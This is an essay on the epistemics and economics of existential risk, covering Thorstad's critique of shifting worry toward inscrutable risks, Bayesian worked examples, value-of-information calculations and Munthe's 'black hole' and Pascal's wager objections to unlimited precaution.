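Scientists have closely studied several possible causes of human extinction and found each unlikely to kill everyone. Astronomers have found nearly all of the largest near-Earth asteroids. Our species has survived many supervolcanic eruptions. *Climate change and longtermism*, a book-length report, estimates that on current policies the sea will most likely rise by 75 centimetres this century and by 10 metres over the next 10,000 years. That would flood many of the world's great cities, but people could move inland.

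People who worry about extinction now tend to worry most about engineered pathogens, advanced AI and dangers nobody has thought of yet. There is far less evidence about these than about the risks that are easier to study. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this shift is a mistake. He calls it "regression to the inscrutable", where an inscrutable risk is one that present science has little means of investigating.

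### Thorstad's charge

The same shift can happen within a single risk. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* describes how it happens with nuclear war. People first argue that the risk is high because of something fairly well understood, such as famine. When further study suggests that famine would be very unlikely to kill everyone, the discussion moves to something much harder to study, such as how the war might change survivors' values and how those values might shape the AI systems they later build.

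In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their podcast on ethics and science, Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad what people should conclude when the risks that can be studied turn out small. He compared the people giving the warnings to the boy who cried wolf. He said they had made a series of claims that were not very plausible and that had failed whenever anyone could check them. He saw no reason to trust similar claims that nobody can check, and thought confidence in those should fall too.

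He also thinks that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a maxim associated with Carl Sagan. He mainly criticizes the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an engineered pandemic causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30. Ord points out that the cost of reading a genome has fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007, that dangerous microbes have escaped from secure laboratories, and that the Soviet Union once employed 9,000 scientists to turn diseases into weapons. As the techniques spread, more people who want to do harm will be able to use them.

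Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, accepts most of these facts but argues that they do not justify an estimate of 1 in 30. He quotes a weapons expert who says the Soviet programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. A thousand-page study for the US government on the dangers of altering pathogens considered no outbreak with more than 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity. Biologists have confirmed only one mammal species wiped out by disease, a rat on Christmas Island.

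A reader replied that Ord's estimate covers the whole period to 2100. Amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it is now, and nobody can observe it yet. Journalists at Transformer make a similar point about attacks planned with AI's help in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* They write that well-informed people still disagree about how worried to be, partly because no such attack has happened. Anyone who insists on direct evidence would have to reject every warning about a future technology, including the correct ones. But the lack of evidence doesn't support an estimate of 1 in 30 over one of 1 in 3,000 either.

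### What makes a claim extraordinary?

Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad how to tell which claims are extraordinary. He answered, "by extraordinary, I just mean implausible", and admitted that his reasons mostly come down to his priors.

Pierson objected that many true predictions would have sounded implausible in 1750, such as people walking on the moon or doctors eradicating smallpox. Thousands of false predictions would have sounded just as strange, so the true ones would have been very hard to pick out. Thorstad replied that what matters is how often people looking for true predictions mistake false ones for true.

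Suppose that one alarming prediction in a thousand is true, and that careful reviewers accept 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Fewer than 2% of the predictions they accept will be true. This supports Thorstad's point that even fairly good reviewers would mostly accept false predictions. But if the prediction is that everyone will die, even a 2% chance that it is true could be well worth acting on.

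The philosopher Richard Chappell objects to how Thorstad assigns the burden of proof. Chappell finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions extreme, so each of them could demand extraordinary evidence from the other. He thinks anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to offer an argument. Thorstad has explained that he rarely stresses in his academic papers how improbable the views he criticises may be, because most of his readers already find them improbable, but many who read Chappell's reply on an effective altruism forum do not. The maxim about extraordinary claims can't settle a disagreement between these two audiences, although evidence such as the Christmas Island rat might narrow it a little.

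### Why worry collects where evidence is thin

Pierson and Gibert also suggested an innocent explanation for the shift that Thorstad criticises. If astronomers can show that asteroids are not much of a threat, and nobody can do the same for AI, then most of the remaining worry should be about AI. A person could accept this and still think the total risk was low. Thorstad agreed that any substantial risk in the near future would have to come from exotic sources, but he saw no reason to think the risk was substantial.

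*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, a post on the same forum, illustrates the innocent explanation with two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of being a machine that always pays out, and otherwise it never pays. One has a model number, so a player can call the manufacturer to find out which kind it is. She will probably learn that it never pays. If so, she should prefer the other machine, which has no markings and which she still gives a 10% chance, even though she has learned nothing new about it.

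By the same reasoning, a perfectly rational person could end up most worried about the risks she understands least. Climate researchers work with tested models and can measure temperature and sea level. Researchers who study the risk from future AI systems rely much more on rough analogies and ambiguous concepts such as "intelligence". She could reasonably worry more about AI for this reason, even if the risk later turns out to be smaller than she feared.

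A commenter thought that 10% was far too high for a danger that merely sounds plausible. Suppose that after careful study, 99 out of 100 such dangers would turn out to have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the other would be certain to. The right starting estimate would then be

(0.99 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.02

### Ten possible causes of extinction

Suppose there are ten possible causes of extinction, and we give each a 2% chance of ending humanity this century. If they are independent, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the total risk is about 18%. Researchers then show that eight of them can't happen. This gives us no information about the other two, so each stays at 2%, and the total falls to about 4%. All of the remaining risk now comes from the two causes nobody could study, but this is no reason to think anyone has made a mistake.

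The result changes if all ten warnings came from the same method, such as one group of people imagining how things could go wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method is worthless and all ten causes are harmless. If the method is sound, each cause has a 4% chance of ending humanity. The average is still 2% per cause. Researchers would be certain to rule out all eight if the method were worthless, but would have only about a 72% chance of doing so if it were sound (0.96 multiplied by itself eight times). By Bayes' rule,

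P(sound | eight ruled out) = (0.5 × 0.72) / (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.42

The chance for each of the other two causes is now 42% of 4%, or about 1.7%. Thorstad is right that our confidence should fall, but here it falls only slightly. Someone who gives a danger only a 4% chance of being real already expects a false alarm, so eight of them are not very surprising.

If the group had given each cause a 40% chance, even a sound method would have less than a 2% chance of producing eight false alarms in a row. Our estimate for each of the other two causes would then fall from 20% to about 0.7%.

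Finally, suppose we somehow knew that the total risk was 18%, whichever causes it came from. If researchers then ruled out eight of the ten causes, the other two would have to account for all of it, and the risk from each would rise to nearly 10%.

| What we assume about the ten causes | Estimate for each unstudied cause before | Estimate after eight are ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 2% | 2% |
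| One doubtful method gave all ten warnings, at 4% each if sound | 2% | 1.7% |
| One doubtful method gave all ten warnings, at 40% each if sound | 20% | 0.7% |
| We know the total is 18% | 2% | 9.6% |

Gibert used the preface paradox to raise the case where the total risk of extinction is already known. In the paradox, an author believes every sentence in her book but also believes that the book must contain a mistake. If she knows that one of her 50 sentences is false, and she has checked 49 and found them true, she should suspect the last one. If she doesn't know that, finding 49 true sentences is a reason to trust the last one too. Thorstad accepted this reasoning, and said that nobody has the independent evidence needed to establish the total risk of extinction in advance.

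Pierson mentioned surveys in which ordinary people put the risk at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 7. Thorstad replied that the individual answers vary so widely that their average means little. Small changes in wording can also change such answers enormously. Even a reliable forecaster may have reached her total by adding up the risk from each cause, and that total should fall when researchers rule some causes out. An independent total would have to come from an argument that does not depend on any particular cause. One attempt is the doomsday argument, a way to estimate how many people will ever live from how many have lived so far, but philosophers disagree about whether it works at all.

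### Who gave the warnings, and what did they claim?

Thorstad must therefore assume that the warnings about the risks we can study and the risks we can't come from the same source, and that this source was confident enough for its false alarms to count heavily against it. Pierson and Gibert's suggestion requires only that the evidence about each cause be mostly separate. The harmlessness of asteroids would be a reason to *raise* the estimate for AI only if the total risk were known.

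Ord's book does not fit Thorstad's assumptions very well. Ord gave asteroids a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, and gave climate change and nuclear war 1 in 1,000 each, so his estimates would not look wrong if none of these catastrophes happened. Thorstad has a better case against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. According to Thorstad, Yudkowsky once thought that self-replicating nanomachines would kill everyone unless somebody built a superintelligent AI to stop them, and later thought that the AI itself would kill everyone. Someone who was that confident about nanomachines should lose some credibility about AI. But it would be unfair to hold his mistake against someone who reached her view of AI for different reasons.

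The meaning of the warnings also matters. The slot machine post distinguishes a person's credence in an event from its actual chance, which is how often it would happen if we could replay history many times with small changes. The 4% in the ten-cause example was a credence. The group could not tell whether a danger was real and thought it probably wasn't.

If they had instead claimed that the actual chance was 4%, and researchers then found that it was one in a million, the group would have been wrong. Even if a sound method made such a bad mistake half the time, it would make eight in a row only once in 256 tries, so eight in a row should lower our confidence in the method from 50% to about 0.4%. Thorstad's argument is therefore much stronger against people who claimed to know the odds than against people who said they couldn't rule something out.

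### When is a risk ruled out?

Real studies seldom rule anything out completely. If each of the eight studied causes kept a 0.1% chance, the total in the independent case would be 4.7% instead of 4%. For climate change, some of the remaining doubt comes from what the models leave out. *The most important climate change uncertainty* points out that economic models of climate damage omit war and mass migration because they are so hard to model, so we can't use these models to estimate how likely war and mass migration are to bring down a civilisation. The post adds that this omission is not a good reason to think collapse is very likely.

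Studying the causes one at a time can also miss how they interact. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises researchers for treating them as almost separate. Humanity might survive a famine or a pandemic alone but find it much harder to survive both together. Ruling out one way in which a technology could kill everyone also does not rule out the others. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people find a rogue superintelligent AI implausible and wrongly conclude that superintelligence poses no existential risk. He thinks superintelligence could also be dangerous because it would make destructive technologies easier for people to build.

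These are reasonable points, but they could let someone avoid ever lowering her estimate. Whenever researchers ruled out one path to extinction, she could name another that was harder to study. She can guard against this by writing down beforehand how much of her estimate depends on each path. If half of it depends on a rogue AI and she becomes convinced that this can't happen, her estimate should fall by half, unless she has learned something new about the other paths.

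### Risks nobody has thought of

The history of existential risks can also support the opposite of Thorstad's conclusion. Ord imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed nuclear weapons, since nobody discovered fission until 1938, as well as engineered pathogens and AI. Even after 1945, nobody proposed nuclear winter for almost 40 years. The most recently discovered risks also seem to be the worst. Ord considers engineered pandemics more than 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, and AI about three times as likely as engineered pandemics. If the trend continues, undiscovered risks may be worse still, and knowing that asteroids are harmless would provide little reassurance.

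But many newly discovered risks turned out to be smaller than they first seemed. In the 1960s and 1970s, serious people feared that overpopulation would soon bring disaster, and the slot machine post suggests that someone hearing the idea for the first time could reasonably have given it a 10% chance of being a major risk. We now know it wasn't one. The newest risks may look worst only because researchers have had the least time to study them. If so, Ord's figures show a trend in people's estimates, not in the dangers themselves.

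Finding that many risks are smaller than first feared would not prove that the early warnings were exaggerated. If ten slot machines each have a 10% chance of paying, on average nine will turn out to be worthless, even though the 10% estimate was correct. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* makes the same point in a note, although the post argues that people have greatly exaggerated the risk of extinction from nuclear war. To find out whether early warnings were too high, we would need to know how many risks looked larger after study as well as how many looked smaller. Mirror bacteria are one risk that came to look larger, since some scientists who had hoped to make them became alarmed after reviewing what was known.

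A better argument for undiscovered risks would rest on the history of technology rather than on anyone's estimates of extinction risk. No weapon in 1930 could destroy a city in an instant, but by 1960 two governments had thousands that could. Technology has given people more power to destroy, which is some reason to expect that future inventions will give them more. It has also given them vaccines and better ways to store food, so it is hard to say how much the risk of extinction has risen overall.

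It is also hard to know what to do about a danger nobody has identified. Thorstad imagined a rich foundation in 1930 that refused to feed the hungry because it wanted to help future generations. Pierson replied that preventing the Second World War would have been extremely valuable. Thorstad doubted that the foundation would have seen the war coming, and thought it might well have spent the money on eugenics, which was popular among wealthy Americans at the time.

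### How low can the estimate go?

Chappell's other reply is that people who confidently dismiss a risk tend to rely on a single model of the future. He first made this argument about the value of preventing extinction, in response to Thorstad, who had argued that preventing it would do far less good than many people think if humanity remained in danger afterwards. Chappell replied that even someone who is 99% sure humanity would remain in danger has to consider the other 1%, in which humanity might survive for an extremely long time.

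As with the collider safety reports, when a model gives an extremely low probability of extinction, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the model is wrong.

*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* shows how much the method of combining estimates can matter. It puts the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, which is the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of two estimates, about 6 in 100 trillion and about 6 in 10 billion. If we thought each estimate equally likely to be right, Chappell's reasoning would require the ordinary average, which is almost 50 times higher. The post concedes that readers should be sceptical of such a low figure, but warns against assuming that every tiny estimate must be far too low.

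Chappell's argument does not show that a more alarming model deserves a 1% chance. Thorstad complains that effective altruists often remind people how large the future could be but seldom how small a probability can be, and he gives one in 10 billion as an example. If we gave the alarming model that probability, it would add almost nothing to the total.

False alarms alone would rarely justify a number that small. In the ten-cause example, it would take 26 false alarms in a row to bring the estimate for the next cause below one in a million with warnings of 40%, and about 260 with warnings of 4%. Thorstad would need to have thought an unstudied risk very unlikely from the start to dismiss it after only eight.

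## When is more research worth its cost?

Someone who can't dismiss an unstudied risk can pay researchers to study it. But research takes money and time, and is sometimes dangerous in itself, so she needs some idea of how much better the expected result of her decision would be if she had the evidence before deciding. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information.

A simple case shows how to calculate it. Suppose a new technology would be worth 100 to society if it is safe and would cost 1,000,000 if it proves catastrophic. The units don't matter as long as both numbers use the same ones. Let p be the probability that the technology is catastrophic. Society can also leave it alone, which gains and costs nothing. The expected value of using it is

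EV(use) = (1 − p) × 100 − p × 1,000,000

This is zero when p is 100/1,000,100, or about 1 in 10,000. On average, society does better by using the technology if p is below this break-even probability and by leaving it alone if p is above it.

### The most that research could be worth

Now suppose that researchers could find out for certain whether the technology is safe. Society would use it only if it was, so the expected value would be (1 − p) × 100. The value of this perfect information is the improvement over what society would have got without it. If p is above the break-even point, society would have left the technology alone and gained nothing, so the research is worth the whole (1 − p) × 100. If p is below it, society would have gone ahead, and the research is worth the average loss it prevents, p × 1,000,000. The answer is always the smaller of the two amounts:

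Value of perfect information = min[(1 − p) × 100, p × 1,000,000]

This comes to 99.9 when p is 1 in 1,000 and to 1 when p is 1 in a million. It reaches its maximum, just under 100, at the break-even probability.

However large the harm, perfect research is never worth more than 100, the benefit society gives up by doing without the technology. If the harm were a trillion instead of a million, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 10 billion, but perfect research would still be worth less than 100. Society can already avoid the catastrophe by giving up that benefit, so it should never spend more than 100 on research.

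### Why an accurate test can be worthless

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000, so that society would leave the technology alone without further evidence. Researchers then offer a test that never gives a false alarm and detects 90% of real hazards. If the technology fails, society leaves it alone, as it would have done anyway. If the technology passes, it could still be a hazard that the test missed. The chance that it is catastrophic and passes is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, so a policy of using it after a pass has an expected value of

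0.999 × 100 − 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = −0.1

Society would do slightly better to leave the technology alone even if it passed the test, so neither result would change the decision and the test is worth nothing. A test that detected 99% of hazards would reduce the chance that the technology is dangerous but passes anyway to 1 in 100,000. Using the technology only after a pass would then be worth 99.9 − 10, or about 90.

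*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves that information has value for a decision only if it might change a person's beliefs enough that her present choice is no longer the best one. The trial of whether chatbots help beginners make viruses might interest scientists whatever it found, but it has value for a decision about safeguards only if some result would lead a company or government to choose differently. Similarly, a moratorium during which nobody learns anything only delays the benefits.

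But judging tests one at a time can be misleading. Suppose society has two of the 90% tests and they miss hazards for unrelated reasons. Together they would miss only 1 hazard in 100, so the pair is worth about 90 even though either test alone is worth nothing. A research programme can therefore be worth funding even when no single part of it is. If both tests tend to miss the same hazards, though, the pair may also be worthless.

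A larger harm doesn't increase the most that research could be worth, but it makes useful research harder to do because the test must be more accurate. If the catastrophe cost a billion and p was still 1 in 1,000, a test would have to detect more than 99.99% of real hazards to be worth anything. Ord and colleagues imagined a collider safety report with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. If such a flaw would hide a real hazard, the report would not be accurate enough to justify going ahead in this case.

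False alarms reduce a test's value much less than missed hazards do. If the 99% test also rejected one in ten safe technologies, its value would fall from about 90 to about 80. Missing one more hazard in every hundred would reduce it by the same amount.

### When the danger exists anyway

Society can't avoid an asteroid by leaving it alone. Suppose a natural threat is real with probability p and would cost 1,000,000, and that a measure costing C would remove it completely. Without more evidence, a government should choose the cheaper of paying C and accepting an average loss of p × 1,000,000. With perfect information, it would pay C only if the threat was real, at an average cost of p × C. The value of the information is the difference:

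min[C, p × 1,000,000] − p × C

The research is never worth more than C, the cost of the protective measure, because the government could buy the measure without doing the research. If C is 100, the break-even probability is again 1 in 10,000. Good news from the research saves the cost of an unnecessary measure, and bad news can lead the government to buy a measure it would otherwise have gone without. Asteroid surveys are research of this kind.

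These limits hold only if society has a safe option and knows what it would give up by choosing it. Sometimes there is no safe option, for example when forgoing geoengineering would leave the world exposed to another disaster. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that using the technology is catastrophic, a 1 in 1,000 chance that not using it is catastrophic, and no chance of both. Perfect information is then worth 1,000, ten times the benefit of the technology. If the harm were a billion instead of a million, the information would be worth a million.

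The limit is also of little use when the only defence would cost most of what society produces, since research could then be worth nearly that much. And a cheap defence might not work. Suppose a threat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, and there are two possible defences. Each costs 100, exactly one works, and there is time to build only one. A government that has to guess which to build still faces an average loss of 500, so finding out which one works is worth 500, five times the cost of building it.

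Research can also have downsides beyond its budget, including, according to Munthe, the delay to any benefits and the risks that the research itself creates. If each year of delay reduces a technology's value by 5 and the 99% test takes ten years, the test is worth about 40 instead of 90. An experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe has an expected loss of 100, more than perfect information could be worth. If the catastrophe meant a loss of a trillion, an accident risk of 1 in 10 billion would be enough to cancel the benefit. The risk of an accident is one reason to study mirror bacteria without making any.

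### The value of keeping options open

Sometimes society can learn more just by waiting. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. People can develop a preserved area later, but they can't restore it after destroying it. If they expect to learn more about what it is worth, they have an extra reason to preserve it for now. Economists call this benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

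Suppose the probability of catastrophe in the running case is only 1 in 20,000. Using the technology now then has an expected value of about 50. If scientists will know for certain next year whether it is safe, and a year's delay reduces its benefit from 100 to 95, waiting has an expected value of about 95, so society should wait. If scientists would learn nothing in that year, waiting would have an expected value of only about 45, and society should go ahead now. It should also go ahead now if it could undo any harm next year by withdrawing the technology.

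Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, pointed out that quasi-option value is not quite the same as the value of information for the decision as a whole. In the example, the prospect of learning raises the value of waiting by 50, from 45 to 95. But it raises the value of society's best option by only 45, from 50 to 95, because without that prospect society would have used the technology immediately, with an expected value of 50.

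Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher's original argument assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. For a new technology, much of the information may come only from using it. In that case, waiting is less valuable, and a small trial may be better if there is a safe way to run one.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) showed that the prospect of better science doesn't always justify more caution today. The paper studied products that people can use in larger or smaller amounts and whose harm builds up over time, as with carbon dioxide. Better information in the future has two opposite effects on how much people should use now. It lets them adapt more efficiently, so they can expect to be better off later and have less reason to hold back now. But it also makes their future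 exposure depend more on what scientists discover, and prudent people prepare for that uncertainty by using less now.

Gollier and colleagues measured these effects with a utility function v, which describes how much people value each level of consumption. Risk aversion is A = −v″/v′ and prudence is P = −v‴/v″, where primes denote derivatives. Better information justifies using less today only if P is greater than 2A. For one standard family of utility functions, this means that relative risk aversion must be below 1. Published estimates of it range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well not hold.

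They also gave a numerical example in which the condition holds. The prospect of much better information reduced the best amount to use at first from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if nobody could remove the pollution faster than it naturally decayed. With higher risk aversion, better information could justify using more. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich conclude that the economic case for greater caution while awaiting better science is weak, even though irreversibility itself favours caution.

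Their result applies best to gradual problems such as emissions. Releasing a self-replicating organism is closer to an all-or-nothing choice, and Arrow and Fisher's argument works well there if people can learn without releasing it. Precautions can also be irreversible. If a government spends heavily on pollution-control equipment and then learns that the damage is small, it can't easily get the money back.

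### Barrett's method for global catastrophes

The running case assumes that people can measure a technology's benefits and a catastrophe's harm on the same scale. But published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, tried to avoid this problem for global catastrophic risks, which include severe damage to civilisation as well as extinction. He compared measures by how much they reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar spent, which doesn't require putting a price on the catastrophe.

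Let c be the cost of the measure that gives the most protection per dollar, and r the reduction in probability it achieves. Research may change which measure that is, or the estimates of c and r. Barrett's formula for the value of the research is

E[c_before × (r_after / r_before) − c_after]

where E means the average over everything the research might find. Suppose the best measure before the research costs $10 billion and reduces the yearly risk by 1 in a million. The research identifies another measure that costs the same but reduces the risk by 1.5 in a million. A government could spend up to $5 billion on the research and still get at least as much protection per dollar as before.

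Barrett illustrated the method with asteroids, dark comets that telescopes have trouble detecting, and nuclear war. He compared a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect asteroids with a $1.8 trillion stockpile that would feed everyone in the world for a year. When the analysis covered only asteroids and comets, the asteroid programme reduced the risk about 20 times as much per dollar as the stockpile. When it also covered nuclear war, the stockpile did about two and a half times better than the asteroid programme, because stored food would also help people survive a nuclear winter. An agency responsible only for asteroids could therefore choose a different measure from a government that considered all three dangers.

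With nuclear war included, there was still a 20% chance that tracking was really the better choice, and perfect information was worth $2 billion. Without nuclear war, it was worth $400 million. The $400 million is harder to interpret, because tracking was almost certain (99.9%) to remain the best choice. By the usual definition, research that almost never changes the choice is worth very little, unless the rare change brings an enormous gain. Barrett says his formula can give research a positive value even when the best choice stays the same.

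Barrett called the example highly idealised. It left out budget limits and most kinds of catastrophe, and its estimate for nuclear war was a rough range between zero and 1 in 1,000 per year. Using risk reduction per dollar avoids putting a price on civilisation, but it still requires estimates of how likely each catastrophe is and how well each measure would work.

### What survives when the probability is unknown

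Munthe thinks this approach is "mostly normatively inert or arbitrary". He accepts that it can show that some knowledge gaps are harmless because closing them would make no difference, but says it leaves most gaps unresolved. Without a probability, the method gives no exact value for the research. If someone chooses a probability just to get an answer, the answer may depend mostly on that choice.

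This table shows how much the value of a test in the running case depends on p. None of the tests gives false alarms.

| Probability of catastrophe | Perfect test | Test that detects 99% | Test that detects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 |

The accuracy of the test is also hard to know. A laboratory can measure how often a medical test detects a disease by trying it on patients known to have the disease. There is no set of known extinction hazards on which to try a safety test, so a claim that the test is 99% accurate rather than 90% may be a guess.

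Some conclusions hold even so. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proposes calculating the value of research under every probability that the evidence allows. If p could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000, perfect information is worth between 1 and just under 100. Research that would settle the question is therefore worth buying at any price below 1, whichever probability is right, and never worth buying above 100. Between those prices, the answer depends on p. Checking only the two ends of the range would miss the highest value, which occurs at the break-even probability between them.

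If every estimate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 is a reason to leave the technology alone, a study that only narrows that range won't help with the decision, but a test that could show the technology to be safe might. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* similarly notes that some decisions are clear without numbers, and that numbers matter more when there are trade-offs or scarce resources.

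Munthe's objection is therefore overstated for a technology that society can safely do without. The limit of 100 does not depend on p or on the size of the harm, so we can use it to rule out some research even when p is completely unknown. We still have to estimate the technology's benefits, but that is usually much easier than estimating the chance of extinction. His objection is much more convincing when every option might be catastrophic, because the value of research then depends on both the size of the harm and the unknown probabilities.

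Using ranges of probability instead of exact ones can also make free evidence seem harmful. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't make a decision worse on average for someone with exact probabilities, because she can choose the best action for each possible finding and can always ignore the evidence. The theorem has conditions, however, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) mentions cases in which other people's reactions to someone's new information leave everyone worse off.

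*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives an example of how the theorem fails for ranges. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. A player can bet on black, winning 3 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. The chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

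If someone tells her which urn the coin toss selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because that urn might contain any mixture, and the bet's expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. If she judges each option by its worst possible expected value, she will refuse the bet and get nothing. She would therefore pay almost 1 not to learn which urn it was, even though the information would be accurate and free. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes a similar case in which a person knows the exact probability of an event until she makes an observation, and then has no idea what it is, whatever she observed.

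Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, since a sensible person could just ignore it. They prefer a decision rule that sometimes permits paying to avoid evidence but never requires it, and they do not conclude that people must always have exact probabilities.

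## Does a possible ultimate harm justify unlimited research and precaution?

If society can safely do without a technology, it should never pay more to study its dangers than the technology is worth. That limit doesn't apply to an asteroid, or to a technology that might save us from another disaster. Munthe asks why spending on any existential risk should ever stop, and his question is hardest to answer in cases like these.

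He starts from the claim that we have extraordinary reasons to avoid an ultimate harm, the loss of everything or almost everything of value. Even a distant or very vague possibility of such a harm therefore deserves attention, and we should at least find out more about it. We usually stop investigating once making a decision matters more than greater certainty. That reason for stopping seems to fail here, because making sure seems more important than anything else we might do with the next euro, so there is always a reason to spend it on the risk.

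The same reasoning applies to protection. A large meteorite may hit the Earth, and people who had moved to another star would survive it. If survival outweighs everything else, we should put all our resources into getting there, even though it may be impossible. Munthe calls each such risk a black hole because it seems to draw in all the resources people could have used for other purposes. He does not accept this conclusion, and says that people who warn about existential risks often want to avoid it too. But he thinks they owe everyone an explanation of where to stop.

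The size of a possible harm does not by itself justify unlimited spending to prevent it. Suppose a programme would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives on average, so a government willing to pay $1 million to save a life should pay up to $8 billion for the programme. The limit is much higher if we also count people who have not been born yet. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. The programme would then save 10 billion lives on average, and the government should pay up to $10,000 trillion, roughly a hundred times what the world produces in a year. Both limits depend on how much the programme reduces the chance of extinction, and for many existential risks nobody can estimate such a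 reduction with any confidence.

There are also reasons to think that something else could matter more than making sure. A society cannot spend everything on telescopes, because the people who operate them need farms and hospitals. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that even someone who cares equally about people whenever they live should not treat existential risk as the only priority, because there are other ways to make the long-term future better. These points show that spending everything on one risk would be a mistake, but they do not rule out spending nearly everything on the distant future and very little on people who need help now.

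### The price of precaution

Munthe defines the price of precaution as everything people give up by being careful. It includes the direct cost of research and protection, any new risks they create, and the benefits that people lose or have to wait for. Money spent on a vague danger also can't be spent on one that people understand better and could easily reduce.

Munthe places attitudes to risk on a scale. At one end, people ignore the danger completely. In the middle is what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls risk neutrality, where an expected harm counts exactly as much as an expected benefit of the same size. At the other end, people forbid so much that they can no longer act. Munthe thinks responsible decisions lie somewhere between risk neutrality and that extreme, because imposing a harm is at least as serious as preventing an equal benefit. Decisions within that range could still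 involve very different sacrifices for the sake of precaution.

The philosopher Daniel Steel requires precautions to be efficient, meaning that they should achieve the chosen level of protection at the lowest cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments could halve a risk for $10 billion, cut it by 90% for $1 trillion, or cut it by 99% for $50 trillion. Efficiency rules out paying $2 trillion for the 90% cut, but it doesn't help governments choose among the three levels, and spending $50 trillion on the 99% cut would still be efficient. Munthe therefore thinks efficiency can't answer the black hole challenge unless something else determines how much protection is enough.

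### Why aren't they all at Mass?

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on God's existence even if reason can't show whether God exists. A believer might gain eternal happiness and avoid eternal torment. The expected value of an infinite reward is infinite at any probability above zero, so it outweighs any finite pleasure the believer gives up.

In February 2015, on his blog Philosophical Comment, Munthe asked why people who argue for spending on existential risks don't all attend Mass. Their usual argument, as he set it out, starts from the claim that some technology might prevent a catastrophe. The catastrophe would be extremely bad, so preventing it would be extremely good. If the catastrophe was going to happen, having the technology would therefore be extremely good, and so there are good reasons to spend substantial resources on trying to develop it.

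These steps leave out how likely the catastrophe is, whether the technology would work, all the other possible catastrophes, and what the same money could do about global poverty. Munthe thought anyone impressed by this argument should be equally impressed by Pascal's wager. He agreed that better arguments exist. When Karim Jebari pointed out that people can take these risks seriously without relying on this argument, Munthe welcomed the suggestion but added that the conclusions then become less obvious.

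Häggström answered Munthe in the 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*. He objected, among other things, that Pascal's wager doesn't support any particular religion. There are many possible gods, and worshipping one may anger another, so the threats of damnation cancel out. Munthe replied that people can also imagine countless ways for everything of value to be destroyed. He argued that either these possibilities cancel out as well, or we should spend everything on preventing the first one that comes to mind and, by the same reasoning, devote ourselves to the first religion we encounter.

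This comparison is only partly convincing. A jealous god might punish people for worshipping a rival, but an asteroid survey doesn't make a pandemic worse, except by using money that could have paid for vaccines. Evidence can also distinguish between catastrophes. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, extend the objection about rival gods to tiny chances of enormous rewards in general. They think we can discount such a chance when someone draws our attention to it, if there are many others symmetric with it. An invented danger usually meets that condition, because we could just as easily have invented the opposite one, but a pathogen that biologists have studied does not. The objection can therefore justify spending nothing on invented dangers, but it doesn't limit what we should spend on dangers supported by evidence.

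Häggström also objected that the probabilities behind religious threats are much less well supported than those behind existential risks. Munthe replied that this objection conflicts with the main reason for taking existential risks seriously, which is that such a great loss deserves attention even when it is very uncertain. People could require a minimum quality of evidence before responding to a threat, but to set that minimum they would need to know how much to spend on getting evidence, which is the question they started with.

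Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile review of Häggström's book, reports the objection differently. In its account, Häggström said that a risk's unknown probability need not be low. That is true, but it doesn't distinguish existential risks from Pascal's wager, because Pascal also treated the probability as unknown. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, consider the wager with imprecise and undefined probabilities as well as extremely low ones.

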